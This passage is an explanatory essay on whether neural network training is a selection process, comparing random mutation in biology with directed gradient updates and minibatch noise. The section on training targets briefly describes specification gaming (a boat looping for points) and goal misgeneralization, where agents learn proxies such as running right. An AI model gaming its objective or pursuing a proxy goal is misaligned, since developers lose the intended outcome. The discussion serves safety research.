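# Directed and random variation in machine learning training and architecture search, and what selection arguments assume

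## What do variation and selection mean when a neural network is trained?

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure. Natural selection also produces things that score well on a measure, reproductive success, and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe training as a kind of evolution. The comparison matters in AI safety because several arguments about what goals an AI system will end up with, known as selection arguments, start from what its training keeps and discards.

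Biological mutations arise without regard to whether they will help the organism, whereas in most neural network training, the algorithm computes each change from the score that the change is meant to improve. How much this difference matters depends on what selection requires and on which score or outcome we consider.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited short definition of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness). While all three principles hold, the population will change.

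The principles are general enough to apply without genes or competition. Cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes, and two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin's simplest case is a test tube in which an enzyme copies RNA molecules and occasionally makes mistakes. One of the resulting mutants resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled at the same rate.

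Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objected that the third principle requires too much. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording requires only that the variation be partly heritable. He called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" in a passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes.

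The three conditions place no restriction on where the variation comes from. If they suffice, variation need not be random, and a population whose mutations tended to be helpful would still evolve by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith accepts this but adds that selection may then explain less of the result. A few definitions do require random variation, and Godfrey-Smith cites as an example a 1999 paper that Lewontin himself co-wrote.

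In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply the same reading to AI, arguing that a guided search for new variants still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. They also distinguish directed variation from guided selection. A dog breeder guides selection by choosing which puppies will breed, but does not control which mutations arise.

### One update, worked through

So a computer calculating the changes does not by itself rule out calling neural network training a selection process. Looking at an actual training step makes it easier to judge whether the description fits.

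A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, its weights. A toy model with a single weight shows how training changes them. The model estimates a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by its weight, *w*, which starts at 1. The training data are two rides, a 1 km ride that cost €3 and a 2 km ride that cost €4. The model estimates €1 and €2, so both estimates are €2 too low.

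The loss is a number that measures how bad the estimates are. A common choice is the average of the squared errors, here (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. For a ride of *x* kilometres that cost *y*, it is

2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

which gives −4 for the short ride, −8 for the long one and −6 on average. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. An update moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 1.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 1.3.

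Large networks have billions of weights. The gradient contains one slope for each weight, and a single update shifts them all at once. The training data is also far too large to process before every step, so the training software draws a small random sample, called a minibatch, and uses the gradient on that. Once the minibatch is drawn, arithmetic determines the update. In the ride example, *w* moves to 1.4 if the minibatch holds only the short ride and to 1.8 if it holds only the long ride. The difference between the gradient on the minibatch (−4 or −8) and the gradient on all the data (−6) is called minibatch noise.

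Training a neural network is not much like the evolution of a population of organisms, because there is only one network, it has no rivals, and nothing dies. Lewontin's scheme has to be stretched somewhat to fit it. Inheritance fits easily, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Variation has to mean any change or alternative that a process produces, including an update to a single network.

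Selection is harder to find, because plain gradient training uses the score to compute each change rather than trying out changes and discarding those that fail. But training does strengthen some of the computations inside the network and weaken others according to their effect on the score. This counts as selection if selection means keeping, copying or strengthening some variants rather than others because of how they score, though a biologist might reasonably find that use of the word loose.

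### Other ways to train and search

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on the results of its own actions. In Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives a representation of its environment's state at each time step, takes an action, and one step later receives a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links states to actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The Gureckis Lab's teaching pages compare reward to a school grade, which rates the work without giving the right answer. The agent therefore has to try different actions, and those sampled actions are a source of variation that the taxi model lacked.

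An evolution strategy is much closer to biological evolution. It makes many copies of a network, adds random numbers to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original network's weights toward those of the copies that scored well.

Architecture search automates design decisions that engineers otherwise make by hand, such as how many layers a network has and how they connect. A search program proposes designs, trains each for a while and uses their performance to decide which to keep or what to propose next. Gradient updates usually still set the weights within each design, so weight training is nested inside the search, and what is true of one process may not be true of the other.

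### Three targets

In all these methods something improves. There are at least three things it could be, and discussions of AI training often slide between them.

The training objective is the loss or reward that the training procedure actually computes. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe training as gradually tweaking a model's parameters to minimise such a function.

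The training objective can differ from what the developers intend, because they usually have to write down a simplified stand-in for what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that did very well on its training objective by looping endlessly in a harbour to collect the most points, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race.

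The model's goal, which nobody writes down, is an outcome that the trained model itself tends to bring about across situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this goal from both the training objective and the programmers' intention, and illustrates the difference with evolution. Natural selection favours, roughly, whatever spreads an organism's genes, but the humans it produced mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. A footnote in the paper warns that the analogy is only an illustration and will not survive intense scrutiny.

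Hubinger and colleagues also use a narrower notion of a model's objective than the one given here. Theirs applies only to a model that internally searches through options and ranks them by an explicit criterion. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, and many trained networks may also work without search. The behavioural notion used here can be applied without knowing what happens inside the model, but it supports weaker conclusions, because a model can reliably bring about an outcome without being able to plan for it.

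A simple video game shows how the targets can separate. In CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and tries to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. Suppose the developers want an agent that fetches the coin wherever it happens to be, but in every training level the coin lies at the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023) writes out two goals that would fit this training equally well:

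- *R* = 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and 0 otherwise
- *R′* = 1 when the agent first gets to the right-hand end of the level, and 0 otherwise

On the training levels the two functions always agree, so an agent that goes for the coin and one that simply runs right can earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) raises another possibility, an agent that heads for the tall wall beside the coin.

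If the coin is moved to the middle of a level, the developers still want the agent to reach it. The reward rule, if applied here, would still reward reaching the coin, but training never computed a reward on a level like this one. The agent's goal could be the coin, the right-hand end or the wall, and experiments are needed to find out which of them an agent acquires.

Terms in this literature can obscure the difference between the training reward and what the developers meant. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which is harmless in a game where the reward rule exactly matches the developers' intent but would be misleading in the boat example.

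### Random with respect to what?

Roughly, a process is directed toward a target if it makes changes more likely because they improve that target. Otherwise, it is random with respect to that target. This definition is enough to show the problem.

In the coin game, a gradient update is directed toward reward on the training levels, because the software computes it from that reward. The same update is random with respect to fetching coins that lie elsewhere. No levels with coins elsewhere entered the calculation, so nothing favoured the update on the ground that it would help there.

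A change can be random with respect to a target and still help, because "random" here describes only how the change came about. For example, an update that makes the agent better at jumping over obstacles is useful wherever the coin is.

Whether training is random therefore depends on the target being considered. One person may say that gradient training is nothing like blind mutation, and another that training could leave a model with almost any goal. They may think they disagree, but both could be right if the first is talking about the training objective and the second about the model's goal.

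*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews accounts of how people might lose control of AI systems, some of which trace the danger to training. One is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that current training techniques inadvertently produce misaligned systems. Forecasts of what goals training will produce differ widely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists some of the leading ones: powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a mix of context-specific habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The post's main observation is that these forecasts share a justification, which is that an AI with any of those motivations would behave during training in ways that reinforcement learning strengthens.

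That is a weakness as much as a strength. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. If training selects on behaviour, and several goals produce the same behaviour, something other than selection must determine which goal the model ends up with. The obvious candidate is whatever makes training reach one of those goals before the others.

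Langosco and colleagues take a similar view of proxies such as "run right". They argue that whether an agent learns one depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the real objective, perhaps because they use simpler features or are rewarded more often along the way. Treating a model's goal as a random draw from all the goals compatible with a good score also assumes something about variation, and evidence that selection is strong doesn't support that assumption.

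## What does it mean for variation to be random?

Biologists commonly say that mutations are random, by which they mean only that an organism's needs don't determine which mutations it gets. In early 2022 a paper in *Nature* argued that mutation is not random in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, where essential genes mutate less often than others. *Is mutation nonrandom?* (2022), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, recounts that opponents of evolution took this as a blow to the foundations of the theory. But a plant that protects its essential genes from damage is still not producing the particular mutations it needs.

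"Random" has at least five meanings in these debates, and a process can be random in one of them without being random in another.

### Equal chances, unpredictability and lack of pattern

In everyday speech, a random process is often one that gives every outcome the same chance, as a fair die does. Mutation is far from random in this sense. *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* (Merlin, 2010) lists biases that geneticists have known about for decades: some genes mutate more often than others, some sites in DNA are at least ten times as mutable as the rest, and ultraviolet light tends to alter stretches where the base thymine occurs repeatedly. These biases need not depend on what would help the organism, just as a loaded die's bias does not depend on which number the player has bet on.

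Random can also mean unpredictable. Burger (2025), in *How Random is Random Mutation?*, notes that Darwin sometimes used "chance" as a name for his ignorance of why offspring vary. Whether something is unpredictable depends on what the observer knows. A computer's random number generator usually applies a fixed formula to a starting number, so anyone who knew both could predict the output that surprises the user. Pence, in *The conflation of "chance" in evolution*, distinguishes this ignorance from indeterminism, in which the causes do not fully determine the outcome.

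Algorithmic randomness is a stricter, mathematical notion that applies to a finished sequence, whatever process produced it. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed it independently in the 1960s. Roughly, a sequence is random if no computer program shorter than the sequence can print it. The string "01" repeated five hundred times is not random, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a thousand coin tosses is almost certainly random, or very nearly so, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. The digits of pi look patternless but are not random by this definition, since a short program can compute any number of them. A list of mutations could be random by this definition whether or not the mutations helped the organism.

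In *Chances and Propensities in Evo-Devo*, Nuño de la Rosa and Villegas (2022) distinguish "random" outcomes, which show no order, from "chancy" processes, whose physical properties generate probabilities. For example, rolling a loaded die is a chancy process with non-random results.

### Random compared with what one expected

In *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, the biologist Wagner (2012) defines events as random if they agree with a stated null model, a statistical description of what should happen by chance alone, and non-random if they depart from it. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. In probability theory, the coin is unfair but its tosses are still random. Most people would nevertheless call it non-random because they expected heads about half the time, and Wagner bases his definition on that kind of expectation.

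In DNA, for example, a null model might give each base (A, C, G or T) the same chance of turning into each of the other three. One of those three changes is a transition, a swap between chemically similar bases (A and G, or C and T), and the other two are transversions, so a third of mutations would be transitions. In fact, transitions are about twice as frequent as transversions and make up about two-thirds of mutations, so mutation is non-random relative to this model. A biologist can build this bias into a better null model. Mutation would be random relative to that model, except that the chance of a C turning into a T can also depend on whether a G is next to it.

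Wagner accepts that non-randomness is then a "moving target" that shifts with our knowledge. He concedes in a footnote that if anyone found the right statistical model of mutation, every mutation would become random by his definition. That may be acceptable to a statistician, but in an argument the word "random" then tells readers little unless the writer also states the null model. Two people can disagree about whether a process is random merely because they expected different things.

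Wagner expects that random mutations will seldom improve fitness, which is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces. He reasons by analogy with machines, since a haphazard change to a complicated machine usually makes it work worse. All the evidence he knows of fits this expectation. But this is a weak test of whether mutations are random, because a process that slightly favoured helpful mutations would also produce mostly harmful ones.

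### Merlin's two conditions

Evolutionary biologists mean something more specific by "random", which they defined in opposition to Lamarckism. In 1809 Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals strengthen their organs by using them and pass the improvement on to their offspring. The modern version, mutational Lamarckism, holds that an environment can induce the very mutations that help an organism live in it.

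The obvious way to deny this is to say that a mutation's occurrence is statistically independent of its benefit. For example, a mutation that protects bacteria against a virus might arise once in ten million cell divisions, whether or not the virus is present.

Merlin argues that biologists cannot have meant independence in this strict sense. The founders of the Modern Synthesis, which merged Darwin's theory with genetics between the 1930s and the 1950s, knew of cases that violate it. For example, a sudden change of temperature can raise mutation rates throughout the genome and also leave organisms badly adapted. In such cases the environment both causes mutations and selects among them, and mutations are most frequent when variation is useful. The founders still held that mutations are random. George Gaylord Simpson, one of them, counted heat-induced mutations as random because they have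 no particular connection with heat tolerance.

Merlin therefore defines directed mutations and treats all others as chance. A mutation is directed only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is more likely to arise where it helps the organism than in surroundings where it would be harmful or neutral.
- In the environment where it is beneficial, it is clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations are.

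She calls a mutation that fails either condition an "evolutionary chance" mutation. She also requires that a physical or chemical process cause the mutation in response to the environment, and that the higher probabilities follow from how that process works.

Her hardest case is a strain of *E. coli* with a defect in *leuB*, a gene it needs to make the amino acid leucine. When Barbara Wright and colleagues (1999) starved these bacteria of leucine, the mutation rate rose in the group of genes that includes *leuB*, and with it the rate of the mutation that repairs the defect. In a 2005 book, Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb took cases like this to mean that some mutations occur when and where organisms need them.

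Merlin explains this more simply. A cell starved of leucine switches on its leucine genes, which exposes their DNA and makes it mutate more easily. The shortage therefore makes the repair more probable, as a directed mutation should be, but it raises the mutation rate across the whole group of genes. The repair is no more probable than the useless and harmful changes around it. It stands out because bacteria that acquire it multiply, while those with other mutations grow slowly or die and are harder to detect.

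Requiring helpful mutations to be more probable than the rest is a strict condition. In 1993 Richard Lenski and John Mittler had proposed a definition based on increases in rate, under which a mutation is directed if it becomes more frequent when, and even because, it is advantageous, while similar but useless mutations show no comparable increase. Merlin treats her conditions as counterparts of theirs, but a mutation can become much more frequent and still be rare. If starvation made the repair a hundred times as frequent and didn't change the rate of any other mutation, the repair would fit Lenski and Mittler's definition even if useless mutations were still far more common.

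### A relation between three things

Razeto-Barry and Vecchi (2013), in *Mutational Lamarckism and the Modern Synthesis view of mutational randomness*, find several definitions deficient, including Merlin's. They hold that neither correlation nor plain independence captures what biologists mean by "random", and they propose conditional independence instead. Two things are conditionally independent if, once we know a third, learning about one gives us no further information about the other.

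Tossing a coin gives the idea. Someone who tosses it more often gets more heads, but given that a toss has taken place, the chance of heads is the same as ever. Likewise, a stressful environment may produce more helpful mutations simply by producing more mutations. To find out whether it does anything else, we have to consider three things together: whether a mutation occurs, which environment the organism is in, and whether the mutation is of a kind that helps there. One way to write the condition for randomness is

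P(helpful kind | mutation, stress) = P(helpful kind | mutation, no stress)

where "helpful kind" means a kind that would help under the stress, and the bar means "given".

Suppose a population of bacteria normally has 1,000 mutations a day, one of which would help a bacterium survive heat. If heat raises the total to 10,000 and the number of helpful mutations to 10, helpful mutations become ten times as common, but their share is still one in a thousand. Conditional independence therefore holds even though plain independence fails. If heat instead leaves the total at 1,000 and raises the number of helpful mutations to 50, their share grows fiftyfold, so the process is no longer random by the standard of conditional independence.

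Merlin would agree about the tenfold increase, since she too counts a general rise in mutation as chance. In the second case, though, the other 950 mutations are harmful or neutral, so if she compares the helpful mutations with all of these together, the helpful ones still count as chance. Merlin also requires the rate to rise in a particular region of the genome, whereas Razeto-Barry and Vecchi later concluded that mutational Lamarckism does not depend on this. Nuño de la Rosa and Villegas report that they consider it an empirical question whether certain stress-induced mutations are chance.

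Whether variation is conditionally independent can depend on which mutations we count. In the starved bacteria, starvation raises the share of mutations that repair *leuB* when we count mutations anywhere in the genome, but there is no sign that it does when we count only those within the exposed group of genes. So here too we have to state the comparison before calling anything random.

### Random changes with orderly effects

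Variation can also be random at one level and orderly at another. Nuño de la Rosa and Villegas illustrate this with RNA, a chain of bases that folds into a shape. Many different chains fold into the same shape, so many single-base changes leave the shape unchanged. The chance that a single-base change turns shape *j* into shape *k* is the number of single-base changes that lead from *j* to *k*, divided by the total number possible in the chains that fold into *j*. If 2,000 changes are possible, and 60 lead to shape *k* but only 2 to shape *m*, then *k* is thirty times as likely to appear as *m*. Yet every single-base change is equally likely, regardless of which shape would be better for the organism.

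Variation of this kind can influence where evolution goes without being directed toward fitness. Nuño de la Rosa and Villegas compare selection to picking coloured balls from an urn, and variation to how the balls get there. Someone who prefers blue may still end up with a red ball if hardly any blue ones go in.

The way bodies develop may even make improvements more likely in general. If an animal's parts can vary separately, selection can change one without spoiling the others, so a mutation is more likely to be useful. This is compatible with Merlin's definition, because no particular mutation arises in response to an environment where it would help.

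### The fluctuation test and the challenge to it

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found a way to test whether bacteria produce mutations in response to need. They exposed *E. coli* to a virus that killed most of the cells. The few survivors and their descendants were resistant. Either contact with the virus had made some cells resistant, or mutations had made them resistant earlier, while the bacteria were multiplying.

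These explanations predict different numbers of resistant cells. A cell that mutates during growth passes the mutation to all its descendants, so earlier mutations produce more resistant cells. Resistance that begins on contact with the virus has no time to spread this way.

Burger illustrates the logic with four families of bacteria that total 64 cells in the last generation, 10 of them resistant. If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, and the families might contain 3, 2, 3 and 2 resistant cells. If mutations arise during growth, the counts might instead be 8, 2, 0 and 0. Assuming each family grew from one cell to 16 in four rounds of division, a mutation just after the first division leaves 8 resistant descendants, and one just before the last division leaves 2.

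The average is 2.5 in both cases. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that figure, is 0.25 for the even counts and 10.75 for the clustered ones. If the virus induced resistance in each cell independently, we would expect a variance of about 2, so a much higher figure suggests that the mutations arose before exposure. Four families are too few for a real test, which needs many separate cultures.

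Luria and Delbrück found large fluctuations of this sort, and other methods confirmed their result. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg pressed a plate of bacterial colonies onto velvet and used the velvet to stamp copies onto several plates containing the virus. Resistant colonies tended to appear in the same places on each copy, so the resistance must have existed before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

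But a virus that kills quickly leaves a cell little time to respond. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues instead starved bacteria by giving them only lactose, which they could not digest, as an energy source. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing for days. The team suggested that cells might have ways of choosing which mutations to produce, and proposed mechanisms such as copying information from RNA back into DNA.

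Their proposal set off a debate that lasted through the 1990s. According to Merlin, its supporters never demonstrated it convincingly, while its opponents described several ordinary mechanisms that could explain the results. For instance, stress may raise mutation rates generally, and an experimenter who looks only for the useful mutation will miss the increase in the others.

Wagner credits better data from Hendrickson and colleagues (2002) with answering the challenge. They studied a strain, standard in later work on the question, in which the faulty lactose gene still functions a little. Cells that happen to have extra copies of the gene can grow slowly on lactose. As they grow, they make more copies, each of which gives the repairing mutation another chance to occur. Ordinary selection could therefore produce what had looked like a directed response in cells that were not growing. Specialists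 continued to disagree about how much of the effect this explains. Even so, Merlin accepts that some mutations arise in response to stress, after selection has begun, which she says contradicts one of the Modern Synthesis's main assumptions.

### Neither accidental nor Lamarckian

The biologists Livnat and Melamed (2023), in *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement*, argue for a third possibility besides accident and a direct response to the environment. Their main evidence concerns a mutation that protects against malaria. It occurs in the gene for one part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In an earlier study, they helped measure how often the mutation newly arises in human sperm. It arose more often in that gene than the identical change did in a related gene, where it gives no protection. It also arose more often in sub-Saharan Africans, whose ancestors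 lived with malaria for many generations, than in northern Europeans.

Livnat and Melamed suggest that long evolution under selection can change how the genome works in ways that make certain useful mutations more likely, though they do not believe that the body detects malaria and produces the mutation. Their clearest example of a mutation made more likely is the fusion of two genes into one. Genes that a cell regularly uses together tend to be open at the same time and in the same part of the nucleus, which makes it easier for a mutation to join them. The joined gene then does by itself what the cell previously had to coordinate. The genes TRIM5 and cyclophilin A have fused at least twice in separate lineages of monkeys and apes, and the resulting protein protects against some viruses, including HIV-1.

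*Interaction-based evolution*, an earlier statement of this view, uses "nonrandom" in yet another sense. It calls a mutation nonrandom if it results from a process belonging to the organism, involving interactions among its genes, rather than from an unintended disruption. A mutation that is nonrandom in this sense is not necessarily helpful.

The evidence for the haemoglobin case is still thin, since it comes from only six base pairs of DNA in each gene and from two populations. Livnat and Melamed concede that the pattern could be a coincidence, although they think this unlikely, and they call for further tests. Livnat and Love, in *Mutation and evolution*, propose a category of "complex conditioned mutation" and think that biologists should revisit the fluctuation test. That test shows that the virus did not induce resistance during the experiment, but it could not detect a bias that had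 built up over many generations. Even if Livnat and Melamed are right, the haemoglobin mutation would be a chance mutation by Merlin's definition, because nothing produces it in response to present conditions.

If some mutations are more likely because they tend to be useful, we must explain how that bias arose. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* makes a related point against Lamarckism. Even if mutational mechanisms contained information about what an organism needed, we would still have to explain how they had acquired it.

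### Blind variation in thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell raised the same issue about human thinking in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that people ultimately gain new knowledge by trying things without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. He preferred "blind" to "random" because he did not think the tries had to be equally probable, or even independent of one another. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is completely predictable, but its search is blind because the position of any aircraft does not affect where the beam points next.

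Campbell gave three conditions for blindness:

- The variations are independent of the environmental conditions in which they occur.
- A correct try is no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than a particular incorrect try.
- A try that follows a mistake does not correct it or make use of the direction of the error.

These conditions are stricter than Merlin's standard for chance. She counts mutations that become more frequent in the heat as chance mutations, but they would not be blind in Campbell's full sense because they depend on the environment in which they occur. The condition about errors also covers the use of feedback from earlier attempts, which the biological definitions leave out. For example, a child looking for a hidden object who keeps going after hearing "warmer" and turns round after hearing "colder" is not searching blindly.

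Campbell knew that much human problem-solving is guided in this way. He held that the guidance came from earlier blind variation and selection, perhaps at another level. This claim goes well beyond his definition of blindness, and we can use the definition without accepting the claim. We can look at how a particular search works to find out whether it uses the direction of its errors.

### Questions to ask of any process

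The definitions conflict in borderline cases, but together they suggest what to ask about any process that produces variation:

1. What is the target, and what would we expect to see if it had no influence on the changes?
2. Are we looking at the changes themselves or at their effects?
3. If the target were different and everything else stayed the same, would the process produce different changes?
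4. Does the process raise the share of changes that help, or only the total number of changes?
5. Are helpful changes more probable than harmful and neutral ones?
6. If information about the target does shape the changes, does it come from present conditions, from the errors of earlier tries or from past selection?

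## Are gradient updates random or directed?

Gradient training with minibatches is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). "Stochastic" means random and refers to the draw of each minibatch. Starting with the gradient on all the data, which involves no random draw, makes it easier to see how much of an update is directed.

### Why a gradient update lowers the loss

Suppose we change every weight by a tiny amount. Each change alters the loss by roughly the slope for that weight times the size of the change, and adding these up gives the total. A gradient update changes each weight by minus the step size, usually called the learning rate, times that weight's slope. Every term in the sum is then minus the learning rate times a squared slope, so

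change in loss ≈ −*η*|*g*|²

where *η* is the learning rate and |*g*|², the squared length of the gradient, is the sum of all the squared slopes. Squares cannot be negative. As long as the approximation holds, the update lowers the loss unless every slope is zero.

The loss *L* = ½(*x*² + 10*y*²), with weights *x* and *y*, forms a valley that curves ten times as sharply in the *y* direction as in the *x* direction. At the point (1, 1) the loss is 5.5 and the slopes are 1 and 10, so |*g*|² is 101. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.01, to 4.49. The update moves the weights to (0.99, 0.9), where the actual loss is about 4.54.

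The missing 0.05 comes from curvature, because the slopes flatten as the weights move downhill. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, give the next term in the approximation:

+ ½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

Here *H*, the Hessian, records how fast each slope changes as the weights change. In the example, *g*ᵀ*Hg* is 1 × 1² + 10 × 10² = 1,001, which makes the term 0.05. Because the learning rate is squared, curvature hardly matters for short steps but dominates for long ones. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first formula predicts a fall of 30.3, which is impossible because the loss starts at 5.5 and cannot go below zero. The loss actually rises to 20.2. The first step raises the loss at any learning rate above about 0.2.

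For short steps, though, a gradient update is about as directed as a process can be. If the loss were ½(10*x*² + *y*²) instead, the update at (1, 1) would mostly change *x*. The update also more than meets both of Merlin's conditions for a directed mutation, because the algorithm makes only a helpful change, rather than just making helpful changes more probable than harmful ones.

### How a random step compares

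About half of all very small random steps from (1, 1) would lower the loss, and half would raise it. When a step is very short, only the slopes matter, and for every direction that lowers the loss, the opposite direction raises it by the same amount.

The larger difference is in how much a helpful step reduces the loss. That depends on the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A step of length 1 in a random direction among *d* weights has components along *d* perpendicular directions, one of which we can choose to be straight downhill. By Pythagoras, the squared components add up to 1, and each averages 1/*d* because the step favours no direction. The cosine equals the downhill component, so its typical size is 1/√*d*.

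Ignoring sign, the cosine of the angle between a random step and the gradient is typically about one over the square root of the number of weights. With two weights it is about 0.7, so a random step has a fair chance of lowering the loss nearly as much as a gradient update of the same length. With a billion weights it is about 0.00003, so a random step that happens to help would typically lower the loss by roughly one thirty-thousandth as much. Evolution strategies have to make up for this by averaging over many tries.

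### The signal and the noise in one update

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write the SGD update as the sum of a step along the gradient on all the data and a remainder, the minibatch noise. If the software is equally likely to draw any example, the noise averages to zero over all possible draws. In the taxi example, the noise is +2 or −2, depending on which ride the minibatch contains.

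Noise that averages to zero still has a cost. The full gradient takes the taxi loss from 4 to 1.3. A minibatch update takes it to 2.0 if the draw picks the short ride and to 0.8 if it picks the long one, an average of 1.4. The extra 0.1 agrees with the formula that Aach and colleagues use, in which noise adds

½*η*² tr(*HΣ*)/*B*

to the expected loss. *B* is the number of examples in the minibatch, *Σ* describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and tr(*HΣ*) weights that variation by the curvature. In the taxi example the curvature is 5 and the variance is 4, which gives ½ × 0.01 × 5 × 4 = 0.1. Doubling the minibatch halves the cost.

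Aach and colleagues measured how noisy real updates are in 433 training runs, on models with 11 million to a billion weights. They used the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of single-example gradients divided by |*g*|² and equals the minibatch size at which the noise is typically as large as the signal. It was in the hundreds of images for image generators and rose to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models.

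If the noise scale is a million tokens and each minibatch holds 100,000, the noise in the minibatch gradient is about three times as long as the full gradient, and the cosine between the minibatch and full gradients is about 0.3. Most of the update is noise, but in a model with a billion weights, its cosine with the downhill direction is still nearly ten thousand times that of a typical random direction.

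These figures are rough, because the measured noise scale can change nearly tenfold with the learning rate. Practitioners use the noise scale to estimate the critical batch size, above which larger minibatches begin to waste data. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) object in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that this estimate rests on strong assumptions. They measured the critical batch size more directly and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, so even a small minibatch gives a good enough direction early in training. They used this finding to train a language model, OLMo 1B, with small minibatches first and larger ones later, and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

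Most language models are trained with Adam, a relative of SGD that averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. The resulting step no longer follows the steepest way down, but multiplying each slope by its own positive number leaves every term in the first-order sum negative or zero, so the rescaling alone does not undermine the argument. The averaging weakens it somewhat, because a direction that was downhill several steps ago may now be uphill.

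### Which definitions call the noise random?

Minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) took noise of equal strength in all directions as its null hypothesis, and its experiments indicated that the real noise has a structure that matters. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) tested whether the noise in a small image classifier has the same main axes as the curvature of the loss. If the axes matched perfectly, the noise along one axis of curvature would be uncorrelated with the noise along any other. The average correlation was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated the noise at random.

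The noise is also stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. In the layers Zhang and colleagues analysed, its variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2, so doubling the curvature multiplies the variance by between two and four. Simplified theories often assume an exponent of exactly 1, as *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) does. By Wagner's standard, minibatch noise is therefore non-random if the null model is equal noise in all directions, but random if it is an even draw from the training examples.

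Someone who has the code, the data and the random number generator's seed can predict the noise in gradient updates. A long record of that noise would also not be algorithmically random, because a short program could recompute it from the data.

In the biologists' sense, variation is random only relative to a target. If the target is the loss on all the data, the noise is random in this sense, because the examples are drawn without regard to whether the resulting update will help with the rest. The noise still depends on the target, since changing the loss function would change the gradient of every example and therefore the noise. To show that a process is directed toward a target, we have to show that its response to the target favours improvements. The noise doesn't favour them, because it averages to zero.

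If the target is the loss on the minibatch alone, the whole update is directed, including the noise, because it moves in the direction that lowers that loss most steeply.

Noise that averages zero can still help on far more or far fewer than half of the draws. If one taxi ride in a hundred had a wildly wrong fare, the noise would push slightly one way on 99 draws in a hundred, on average, and very hard the other way on the remaining one.

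Over many steps the noise can have an orderly effect. Each nudge changes where the software computes the next gradient, so nudges that would cancel at a single point need not cancel along a path. Geiping and colleagues review calculations in which SGD with a small learning rate behaves on average as though it were lowering a modified loss,

*L* + (*η*/4) × (average squared length of the minibatch gradients)

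For the taxi model, the average of 4² and 8² is 40, which is the squared full gradient, 36, plus the variance of the noise, 4. The variance part penalises weights at which different samples give very different gradients. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) derive a similar penalty for SGD with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and find that the effect of the noise in Adam depends on the batch size. So minibatch noise is a little like single-base changes in RNA, which are random with respect to fitness but still produce some shapes far more often than others.

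### Experiments that change or remove the noise

Many researchers have believed that networks work well on new data because of the noise in minibatch gradients. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training without the noise. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. When trained with ordinary SGD on minibatches of 128 images, the network classified 95.70% of the held-out images correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.42% when they kept the same settings but used the full gradient at every step.

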